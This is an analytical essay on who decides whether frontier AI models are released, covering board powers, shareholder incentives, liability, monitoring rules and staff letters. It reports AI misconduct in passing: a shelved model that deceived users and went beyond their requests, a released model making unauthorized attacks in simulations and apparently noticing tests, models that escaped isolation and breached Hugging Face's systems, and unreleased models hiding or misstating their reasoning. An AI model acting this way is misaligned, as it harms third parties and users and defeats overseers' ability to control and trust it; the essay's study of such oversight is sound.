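OpenAI's board has more written power than its advisers. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. When the company restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general stated that the committee could halt a release even if it was permissible under the company's own risk thresholds.

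The two boards' powers could fail in different ways. OpenAI's board can overrule any deployment, but only if it learns of the problem in time and chooses to act. Anthropic's board must review the case before one kind of decision takes effect, but in ordinary cases it is told afterwards. Senior NASA officials had full authority to postpone Challenger's launch, but that authority did not help because nobody told them about the O-ring problem.

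The companies also differ in who can change the rules. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends changes and leadership decides. OpenAI's leadership can relax safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It must announce that it is doing so, stay more protective than the rival and judge that the overall risk will not rise meaningfully. OpenAI's framework does not require board approval for this, whereas Anthropic's would.

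In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law. It covers risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It does not change who decides on deployment, but it gives the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversight of these risks for European purposes.

It is less clear how OpenAI organizes the people who assess the danger. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had broken up its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and given the work to senior staff in other teams. A spokesperson denied this in TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) and said the research leaders for hacking, biological and chemical, and self-improvement risks all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

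### A revision that OpenAI promised before Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. In April 2025, OpenAI had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Eleven days later, it promised a revised framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company considered the original framework, written largely in December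 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own.

On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was Critical and still referred readers to the 2025 framework. Two days later, the company released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger protections against harmful hacking, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still "working on a framework" for the safety documentation it now wanted before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

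OpenAI therefore seems to have released its first Critical model without having finished the update it had expected to make beforehand. The new safeguards may still have been good enough. But OpenAI had set the timetable itself and didn't need anyone else's permission to miss it.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model's risks are acceptable. When a model has reached one of the framework's dangerous capability levels, an internal governance body must find the safety case adequate before the model becomes generally available. An earlier version named three councils within Google that might do this, including one for the safety of artificial general intelligence.

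Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 gives the decision to "a leadership team", which can approve a release or ask for more tests or safeguards. Under the framework, Meta would not release a model whose risk remained high, and would stop developing one whose risk it judged critical and could not reduce. The August 2025 Risk Management Framework from xAI (now SpaceXAI) makes "risk owners" on its staff responsible for particular dangers, but is less specific about who approves a release.

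These three documents show that the deployment decision is made inside the company, but not which executive would be accountable for it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what that person knew or stood to gain.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Jain explained the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what users had asked without checking with them.

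Jain gave the reasons, but OpenAI did not say who had made the decision. Under the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a designee would have made it on the Safety Advisory Group's advice, unless the board stepped in. Who decided matters for the incentive argument. If the chief executive followed the advisers, someone with much to gain from the launch gave it up after hearing the evidence, as the Challenger commission thought NASA's senior officials would have done. If the board's committee forced the decision, the case is evidence that a veto works but shows little about the chief executive.

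Either way, the company gave something up. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, points out that the news came the day before OpenAI's developer conference, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson also notes signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of safety concerns, and thinks OpenAI must have known this. That counts against the idea that it was a publicity stunt, which cynics might suspect because a model too dangerous to release sounds impressive.

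The decision is only weak evidence against the view that people who gain from a release will always go ahead, because OpenAI also had commercial reasons for it. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a worse product as well as a more dangerous one. OpenAI's agents had already broken into other organizations' systems that year, and another incident could have brought lawsuits and more bad publicity. The company lost only a little time, because it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

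It is also not obvious what standard OpenAI required a model to meet. On the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, had made unauthorized attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The model often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

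### Models that only the company uses

Some dangers arise before a company decides whether to release a model. In mid-2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards reduced to show their full ability. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to target it. OpenAI's decision to run the test exposed Hugging Face, which was, in Perrow's terms, a third-party victim.

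Both companies' frameworks cover some internal models. Anthropic includes an internal model in its Risk Reports if it could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models in earlier reports. These include at least any model that does large-scale research entirely on its own. Once Anthropic concludes that a model is significantly more dangerous in these ways than those it has already publicly analyzed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, so outsiders may learn about the model only after it has been in use for weeks. The next Risk Report must also discuss how the company decided to use the model and whether that decision still looks reasonable.

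OpenAI's framework covers AI agents used only inside the company if they substantially advance the state of the art. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI went further by stopping reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks and putting its largest planned training run on hold. Anthropic also judged its own safeguards but came to the opposite conclusion. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down.

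OpenAI also introduced something close to stop-work authority. Automated monitors check the models during training and testing, and send an urgent alert to the safety, security and research teams if a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The Titan and the Deepwater Horizon lacked this kind of rule, in which everyone knows the condition for stopping in advance. The rule also puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to prove that the booster would fail.

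The rule lets staff pause a training run but not a product launch, and a fast-moving model could still do a lot of damage in half an hour. The monitoring also takes a lot of computing power, roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treated internal deployment as a separate stage between research and release, with alignment tests and close monitoring.

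Executives could misuse an internal model that has fewer restrictions than the public version. Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate research, every developer prevent its insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around the rules on use. Anthropic does not promise to meet such industry-wide recommendations if its rivals don't.

### Outside evaluators

Anthropic must commission an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The Trust can also request a review at any time, and it approves the choice of reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic.

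The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the officer have already approved the report. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the review finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, which would make the review more useful to them.

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared their role to that of the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently, although OpenAI can remove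 confidential information and ask for delays.

Embedded evaluators can learn things that executives have not told the public. Comparing them to bank examiners overstates their power, however, because bank examiners work for a government agency that can order a bank to change what it does. The AI evaluators are there at the companies' invitation, and their influence depends on what they publish and who acts on it.

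### Whether a government can block a release

No US law requires a developer to get federal approval before releasing a model. California's law requires large developers to publish a framework and report serious incidents, but it does not let the state stop a release. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but companies do not need its permission to launch one. In China, by contrast, providers of many generative AI services for the public must register them with the internet regulator before launch.

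Members of Congress have proposed several changes, including the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026 after the Hugging Face incident. According to Rep. Ted Lieu's office, the bill would require companies to be able to shut down, slow or suspend their models. That requirement would ensure that someone could stop a model, but it would not by itself give anyone the power to forbid its release.

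Three later proposals would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), a comparison in the AI policy publication Transformer. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies. None of the three had become law by early December.

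The proposals differ partly in who has to prove what. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer could not release a model until the regulator approved it. Under a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress, published by Politico in October, the government could block a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. A regulator with inconclusive evidence about a model could be in the same position under the draft bill as Thiokol's engineers were.

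The developers agree that they should not be the only judges of whether to deploy a model. Anthropic thinks its recommendations for the industry would probably work best if third parties decided whether each developer's safety arguments were adequate. OpenAI wants stronger public institutions to evaluate models before deployment. Jackson calls it negligent to rely on any private company for this decision, because having the best model on the market is so profitable.

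A government veto would work only if the regulator knew about the danger and was willing to act on it. Japan's regulator learned of TEPCO's tsunami estimate too late, and the NRC knew of the risk at Davis-Besse but let the plant keep running.

### How practice may differ from the documents

A board's written powers may be hard to use. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and took him back within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025 whether the committee had ever halted a release. If the committee has never done so, it may be weak, or executives may avoid proposing anything it would reject, and nobody outside can tell which without its records.

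Deployment decisions also depend heavily on judgments that the frameworks cannot settle in advance. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. When test results are ambiguous, the people who interpret them have much of the power over deployment, even if someone else signs the decision.

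Companies can also change a rule shortly before it applies. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with the skill to steal a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. The company called the revision minor and argued that the dangers did not depend much on the few employees who might be able to steal a model. That may be right, but a rule restrains a company less than its text suggests if the company can change it at such short notice.

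Advisers may have more influence than their formal role implies. George Hardy at NASA disagreed with Thiokol's objection to launching Challenger, but he would not have launched over it. If OpenAI's chief executive never overrules the Safety Advisory Group, the group effectively has a veto. The companies do not publish how often executives reject their advisers' recommendations, which would be the most direct evidence of who decides in practice.

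The table sets out the written position at Anthropic and OpenAI, along with the powers of people outside them.

| Role | Knowledge | Voice | Veto over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who test the models | Know the evidence best | Write the reports | None, though OpenAI's can pause a training run after an alert |
| Other employees | Anthropic: at least 200 see full Risk Reports and others see lightly redacted ones. OpenAI: a summary on request | Can report suspected breaches | None |
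| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Sees the reports on capabilities and safeguards | Recommends | None |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Sees the full report and the criticism | Decides with the chief executive | Probably, but the policy has no rule for disagreement |
| Chief executives | See the same material as their advisers | Decide | Yes |
| Anthropic's board and Trust | Normally receive the report after the decision | Can question executives; the Trust can request an outside review | Only if the case depends heavily on rivals' risks |
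| OpenAI's board and its safety committee | Can demand reports | Review decisions | Can delay or reverse any release |
| Embedded evaluators | See internal information within agreed limits | Publish their findings | None |
| US federal government | Depends largely on what companies disclose | Can ask for changes | None before release; bills pending |
| European Commission | Can demand documents | Can ask for changes | Can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU |
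| General public | Sees redacted reports | Can lobby politicians or stop using the product | None |

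## Who at an AI developer would be harmed by a catastrophe, and who gains

An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the developer's executives and engineers too. In almost any smaller catastrophe, nearly all the victims would be people outside the company. In both cases, a few people inside the company have far more to gain from going ahead with development than anyone outside it.

### Two classes of catastrophe

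OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework applies its threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage to four kinds of danger: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation (such as interfering in elections), chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks and accidents, and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and includes anything a model does on its own that would be murder, extortion or theft if a person did it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a higher threshold for "severe harm", at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.

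A disaster could meet either threshold without hurting anyone at the company. Suppose a developer has 10,000 staff, about 1 in 800,000 of the world's 8 billion people. If an incident killed 50 people at random, the chance that any of them worked for the developer would be about 1 in 16,000. If it killed 5,000, the chance would be about 1 in 160. An engineered disease that killed one in every thousand people worldwide would kill 8 million, including about ten of the developer's staff.

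Some people would be more likely than others to be harmed in a catastrophe. A cyberattack on hospitals would mostly harm patients. A disease might spread quickly through San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, but their well-paid staff can work from home and get good medical care. Staff might be at more risk from a loss of control, because a model that resisted being shut down could threaten the people able to shut it down.

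Human extinction would also prevent future generations from existing, a loss that a company would ignore if it counted only its own staff. Even among people alive now, the staff's lives are a tiny part of the loss. At $10 million per life, the lives of the 10,000 staff are valued at $100 billion and those of all 8 billion people at $80,000 trillion. A company that fully weighed its staff's lives but nobody else's would accept up to a 1% risk of extinction for a gain of $1 billion, while one that counted everyone alive would accept a risk of only about 1 in 80 million for the same gain.

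If the people in charge had little to gain by going ahead, fear of their own death could restrain them even if they didn't care about the other 8 billion people.

### Shareholdings at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's founders have a lot to gain. The company first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*, valued each of the seven founders' holdings at about $20 billion the day after trading began. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, but the pledges are not legally binding.

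Anthropic's founders own almost equal numbers of shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, lists 240.6 million for the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 242.4 million for Jared Kaplan, who became Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024. When they decide on a deployment, each can check the other's reasoning, but both would gain almost equally from a rise in the share price.

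Employees hold less, though still a lot. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026) puts the combined holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at $232 billion, or about $44 million each. A few very large holdings pull up that average. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites estimates that about 600 early employees have more than $100 million and up to 2,800 have more than $10 million, so the typical employee has around $10 million.

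People who sell shares have less to lose if the company later fails. Each of the seven founders sold about $280 million of stock in the offering, so they would all still be rich if the company collapsed. Fore reports that other employees could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and another 35% after the company announces its 2026 results.

Members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are supposed to have no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares, the stock that lets the Trust elect directors has no economic value. But the directors it elects may own shares. The founders also control 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters, although they own only about 10% of the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together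 can overrule the Trust. This means people with large financial stakes could override its decisions.

OpenAI's staff have also become rich. In October 2025, current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation. But Sam Altman told a Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. An executive without shares can still gain fame and influence from a successful model, though these are harder to measure than a shareholding.

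### The acceptance threshold for a founder, an engineer and a member of the public

If a disaster would wipe out the gain, a person's acceptance threshold is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. To apply this to an AI developer, assume that:

- The company is deciding whether to release a model, and its share price will rise by 10% if all goes well.
- A founder has $20 billion of shares and an engineer has $10 million, so they would gain $2 billion and $1 million.
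- A member of the public has no shares but would get $100 worth of use from the model.
- The member of the public values their own life at $10 million. The founder and the engineer value theirs at ten times their shareholding, since rich people will usually pay more to avoid a small risk of death.
- All three care only about their own life and money.

The table compares extinction with an outbreak that kills one person in every thousand at random. After the outbreak, either the company fails and its shares become worthless, or it escapes blame and the shares return to their original price.

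| Who | Extinction | Outbreak, company fails | Outbreak, company escapes blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 1% | 9% | 91% |
| Engineer | 1% | 9% | 91% |
| Member of the public | 0.001% | 1% | 1% |

The founder and the engineer accept a 9% risk of an outbreak but only a 1% risk of extinction, so sharing the danger does make them more careful. Yet 1% is still a thousand times the risk of extinction that the member of the public would accept. All three would die, so the whole difference comes from what each of them gains. The public's thresholds are also close to the right ones for society as a whole, because the public receives most of the total benefit and suffers nearly all of the loss.

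In the outbreak, the founder has far more to lose from a fall in the value of their shares than from the danger to their own life. The 1-in-1,000 chance of dying counts as a loss of $200 million, compared with $20 billion if the company fails.

The founder and the engineer have the same thresholds because both gain 10% of their wealth and value their lives at ten times their wealth. If they valued their lives at $10 million, like the member of the public, the engineer would accept a 9% risk of extinction and the founder a 99.5% risk. The founder's figure is absurd, since nobody with $20 billion would accept that risk.

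Other assumptions would make the founder more cautious. A founder who planned to give away 80% of the gain, and did not care what the donations achieved, would accept only about a 0.2% risk of extinction. Another $2 billion may also mean little to someone who already has $20 billion. In practice, the choice is often whether to release a model now or in a few months. If waiting would lower the company's share price by only 1%, the highest extinction risk the founder would accept would fall to about 0.1%.

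A trustee with no shares would have the same thresholds as the member of the public, apart from any gain in standing. This is a good argument for giving trustees a wider veto.

### Age and hoped-for medical benefits

The table leaves out what could be the largest gain of all, which is a much longer life. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares launching superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. He supposes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured aging and kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Where x is the probability that launching it kills everyone, launching increases a person's life expectancy if:

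(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever x is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%, still far above the 0.001% in the table.

A person who expected such benefits could therefore accept a very high risk of extinction even though they would die too. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* likewise argues that selfish people who value their own survival should take riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity, because they stand to lose only their own remaining years, while humanity would also lose its future.

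Bostrom's 97% comes from comparing launching immediately with never launching. When he allows for waiting while researchers make the technology safer, the best option in his models is often to pause for months or a few years once the technology is ready. He also points out that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once. He leaves future generations out of the analysis, and in an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he wrote that he would not argue that leaving them out was the correct moral stance.

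Age matters more once waiting is an option. In a rich country, a 70-year-old has about a 2% chance of dying in the next year, and a 40-year-old about 0.2%. Suppose a year's delay would reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. If both people cared only about living long enough to receive the cure, the 40-year-old should wait and the 70-year-old should not.

Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day worldwide means that about 0.8% of people die each year. Altman and Dario Amodei are both in their early forties, when the yearly risk of death is usually lower than that, so on this reasoning they have less cause to hurry than the average person. Some outsiders, if they could decide, might therefore accept more risk than the executives would.

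People do not always reason this way about their own lives. Olle Häggström, who is 58, rejects the case for speed in *Full speed ahead*. He writes that Amodei has more influence than almost anyone on whether Häggström will live to 65.

### Shelters

Altman told The New Yorker in 2016 that he kept guns, gold, antibiotics and gas masks, and had land in Big Sur, California, that he could fly to. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told colleagues in 2023 that they would build a bunker before releasing artificial general intelligence, according to Karen Hao's 2025 book *Empire of AI*. Mark Zuckerberg, who controls Meta, has built an underground shelter at his estate in Hawaii, though he has described it as more like a basement.

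A shelter could help in some of the smaller catastrophes. Stored food and a generator would be useful if a cyberattack cut off the power for weeks, and someone who could live in isolation for months might avoid an outbreak. The owner would then be safer than the public, which would widen the split between who decides and who bears the risk.

A shelter probably wouldn't save anyone from an AI system capable of killing the rest of humanity, because the system could find the people inside or outlast their supplies. Altman said in 2023 that none of his preparations would help if artificial general intelligence went wrong.

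Shelters probably have little effect on the incentives of someone who owns a large part of the company. If the founder in the table were certain to survive the outbreak, the threshold would rise only from 9.0% to 9.1%, because the founder would still lose the shares. Owning a shelter is also weak evidence of what a person expects from AI, since a shelter would be useful after an earthquake or in a war too.

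### Legal liability and insurance

An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* considers misbehaving AI an operational risk that grows as companies give AI agents more autonomy and access to real systems. He thinks such misbehavior could cost investors money through lawsuits and tighter regulation.

A rich developer could pay for the harm from the smallest catastrophes. Mowshowitz calculated in October 2026 that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, even before it sold shares to the public. It could easily cover $1 billion of damage. But a cyberattack that did $500 billion of damage would cost almost four times what it had, and $131 billion would be less than 0.2% of the loss from the outbreak in the table. The threat of lawsuits therefore weakens as the possible disaster gets worse, as Shavell's theory of judgment-proof companies predicts.

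Insurance would cover little of the damage from a catastrophe. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million is less than a third of the damage that counts as catastrophic under OpenAI's own framework. US federal law requires nuclear plants to carry insurance but has no such requirement for AI developers.

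Victims would also have to prove that a particular model contributed to the harm. That might be impossible if an attacker had used several companies' models, or had left no record of which one helped. In the table, escaping blame raises a founder's threshold from 9% to 91%.

Anthropic's legal form does not give outsiders much more protection. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. But under Delaware law, only stockholders with large enough holdings can sue to enforce that duty. Someone injured in an AI-assisted attack could still sue for damages, but could not sue to make the directors weigh public safety properly before a release.

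Extinction would leave nobody to sue and no court to hear the case. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* made fun of the problem by drafting a warning to investors that a company's products might cause civilization to collapse. Mowshowitz says Anthropic's actual filing mentions the risk of extinction only briefly, and he thinks the company plays down the danger. Investors have no financial reason to demand more disclosure, because their other investments would also be worthless after extinction.

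### Sincere beliefs

Money and danger may matter much less than what people at these companies believe. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said staff there "earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. He put the chance at more than 10% within a decade but considered the risk from current models low. Someone with those views could support releasing today's model but oppose building a much stronger one, even if their shareholding stayed the same.

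The table also assumes that stopping removes the danger. Someone who believes rivals would build the same thing anyway may think going ahead adds almost no risk, or even reduces it. That person could release a model without valuing money over lives, and would do so even without owning any shares.

Anthropic's history partly supports this objection. Its founders left OpenAI to start the company in January 2021, long before their shares were worth billions, so their fortunes cannot be the original reason for their beliefs about AI. The pledges to give most of the money away also suggest that they want more than personal wealth, although wanting to fund causes they choose is still a reason to want the share price to rise.

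But a belief that began sincerely can become hard to give up. If the founders now concluded that Anthropic should stop building stronger models, each might lose billions of dollars and the respect of colleagues who disagreed. Even if they were honest, they could examine arguments for stopping more harshly than arguments for continuing. The trustees see the same Risk Reports but own no shares. If they often judged a release too dangerous when the founders did not, the founders' financial stake would be a plausible reason, though the trustees might also have held different beliefs from the start.

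## What AI company staff and executives have said and done about the risk

Some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have told reporters that they want more restraint than the executives who can approve releases, as we would expect if money or authority makes people less careful. But several executives have also asked for slower development, and their published estimates of the danger are at least as high as those of their staff.

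### The Axios report of November 2026

In *AI employees sound alarm* (November 24, 2026), Mills described debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, drawing on interviews with more than two dozen people who knew about them. These people said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. In internal tests, the models had been very hard to contain or control, and the most advanced had sometimes hidden their reasoning or given a false account of it. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

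Employees who understood the consequences of releasing these models feared that executives would choose profit over safety. Several also thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were. Better reports would help executives who don't understand the risks, but not those who already do and want the revenue.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model inside the company "doesn't make it safe", that Anthropic might hold back even when this cost it money, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra two months earlier.

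The report is good evidence that some insiders are alarmed, but it does not show how many. The two companies had about 16,000 staff between them that summer, and the sources made up at most about 1 in 600 of them, since some sources were outsiders. Alarmed people also have more reason to call a reporter than contented ones. Because the sources were anonymous, readers cannot tell who had tested the models and who had heard about them from a colleague. The fear that executives will choose profit is a prediction, and Mills does not describe a release that staff opposed and executives approved.

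### Estimates of the risk

When Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave his estimate of more than 10% in September 2026, he added that the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Samuel Marks, who leads an Anthropic team that studies how to supervise very capable AI systems, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, the pattern is the opposite of NASA's, where managers thought the shuttle was much safer than engineers did.

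Company heads have given similar figures, several of which appear in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

| Person | Position | Estimate | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |
| Elon Musk | Head of SpaceXAI | Up to 20% | Human extinction |
| Evan Hubinger | Research lead at Anthropic | More than 10% | AI killing everyone within ten years |
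| Geoffrey Hinton | AI pioneer who left Google in 2023 | 10–20% | Human extinction |

Amodei's estimate includes outcomes in which things go very badly without everyone dying, and it has no time limit, so his higher figure doesn't mean he is more worried than Hubinger. Still, it is only about two and a half times Hubinger's, whereas the shuttle managers' and engineers' estimates differed by a factor of a thousand. In 2023, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement, reported by Time, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

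Nobody appears to have published a survey of a representative sample of staff at frontier AI developers. The nearest substitutes are surveys of AI researchers in general. For the largest, the research group AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, and roughly one in seven took part. Half of those who answered put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5% or more. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main association of AI researchers, declined because he thought many of the questions assumed a doomer's point of view, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If other skeptics also declined, the survey's result is too high.

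The wording of the question makes a large difference. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports on another survey, in which researchers said in their own words what worried them most about AI. Only 3% mentioned existential risk. The share was the same in industry as in universities, which suggests that working for a company does not by itself change how often people raise the subject. Neither survey compares staff with executives.

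People who agree about the total risk can still disagree about whether their company should stop. Suppose a founder thinks the chance of extinction is 25% if the company carries on and 24.5% if it stops, because rivals would build the same thing. Carrying on adds half a percentage point, which is less than the 1% that the founder in the earlier example would accept. An engineer at the same company might also put the risk of carrying on at 25%, but want to stop because they think this would persuade rivals to stop too and reduce the risk to 20%.

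Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that building AI is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how carefully people build it. He founded Anthropic believing that a careful company could make the whole industry safer by example and leave the world in less danger than if the company did not exist.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

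In July 2026, employees of several AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to slow the automation of AI research if that became necessary. More than 1,100 people signed on the first day, and the total soon passed 1,200.

The signers were a small minority of the staff. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a calculation that divides the number of signers by the number of employees listed on LinkedIn.

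| Company | Share who signed | Signers | Employees (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

Senior people were more likely than others to sign the letter. Mowshowitz thinks the organizers concentrated on them, and that far more than 4% of the best-known researchers signed. Amodei signed, as did Jared Kaplan, whom Anthropic had appointed in 2024 to approve deployments alongside the chief executive. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its head of safety, Saachi Jain, also signed. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter.

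The letter is therefore not a case of cautious staff opposing reckless leaders. Its signers also ask for the ability to slow down later, without requiring a company to give up anything now. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that they did not want a pause (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

Their own comments vary widely. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a plan would be better than a panicked response to a crisis, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

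The letter is weak evidence about the views of the 90% or more who did not sign. Some may have disagreed, and others may not have seen it or may have been afraid to sign. In akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list from the first day, 267 of the 1,134 signers are anonymous. Nearly a quarter therefore withheld their names, even though the letter's requests were very modest and the two companies where most of the signers worked supported it.

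Another letter from 2026 shows a sharper disagreement between staff and management. Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI urged their companies to resist US military pressure to loosen limits on how it could use their models, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance within the United States or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk. Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had turned down, so the employees who signed seem to have wanted more restraint than their own executives did.

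### Amodei's proposals and their critics

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for AI companies to slow down. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, he feared that a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He wanted every developer to give outside evaluators the same access that employees have, and said Anthropic would do so even if the others did not. He also wanted democratic governments to agree on safety standards and then seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

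*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how Musk, Altman and Hassabis all backed the essay within nine hours. Three days earlier, OpenAI's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) had already called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

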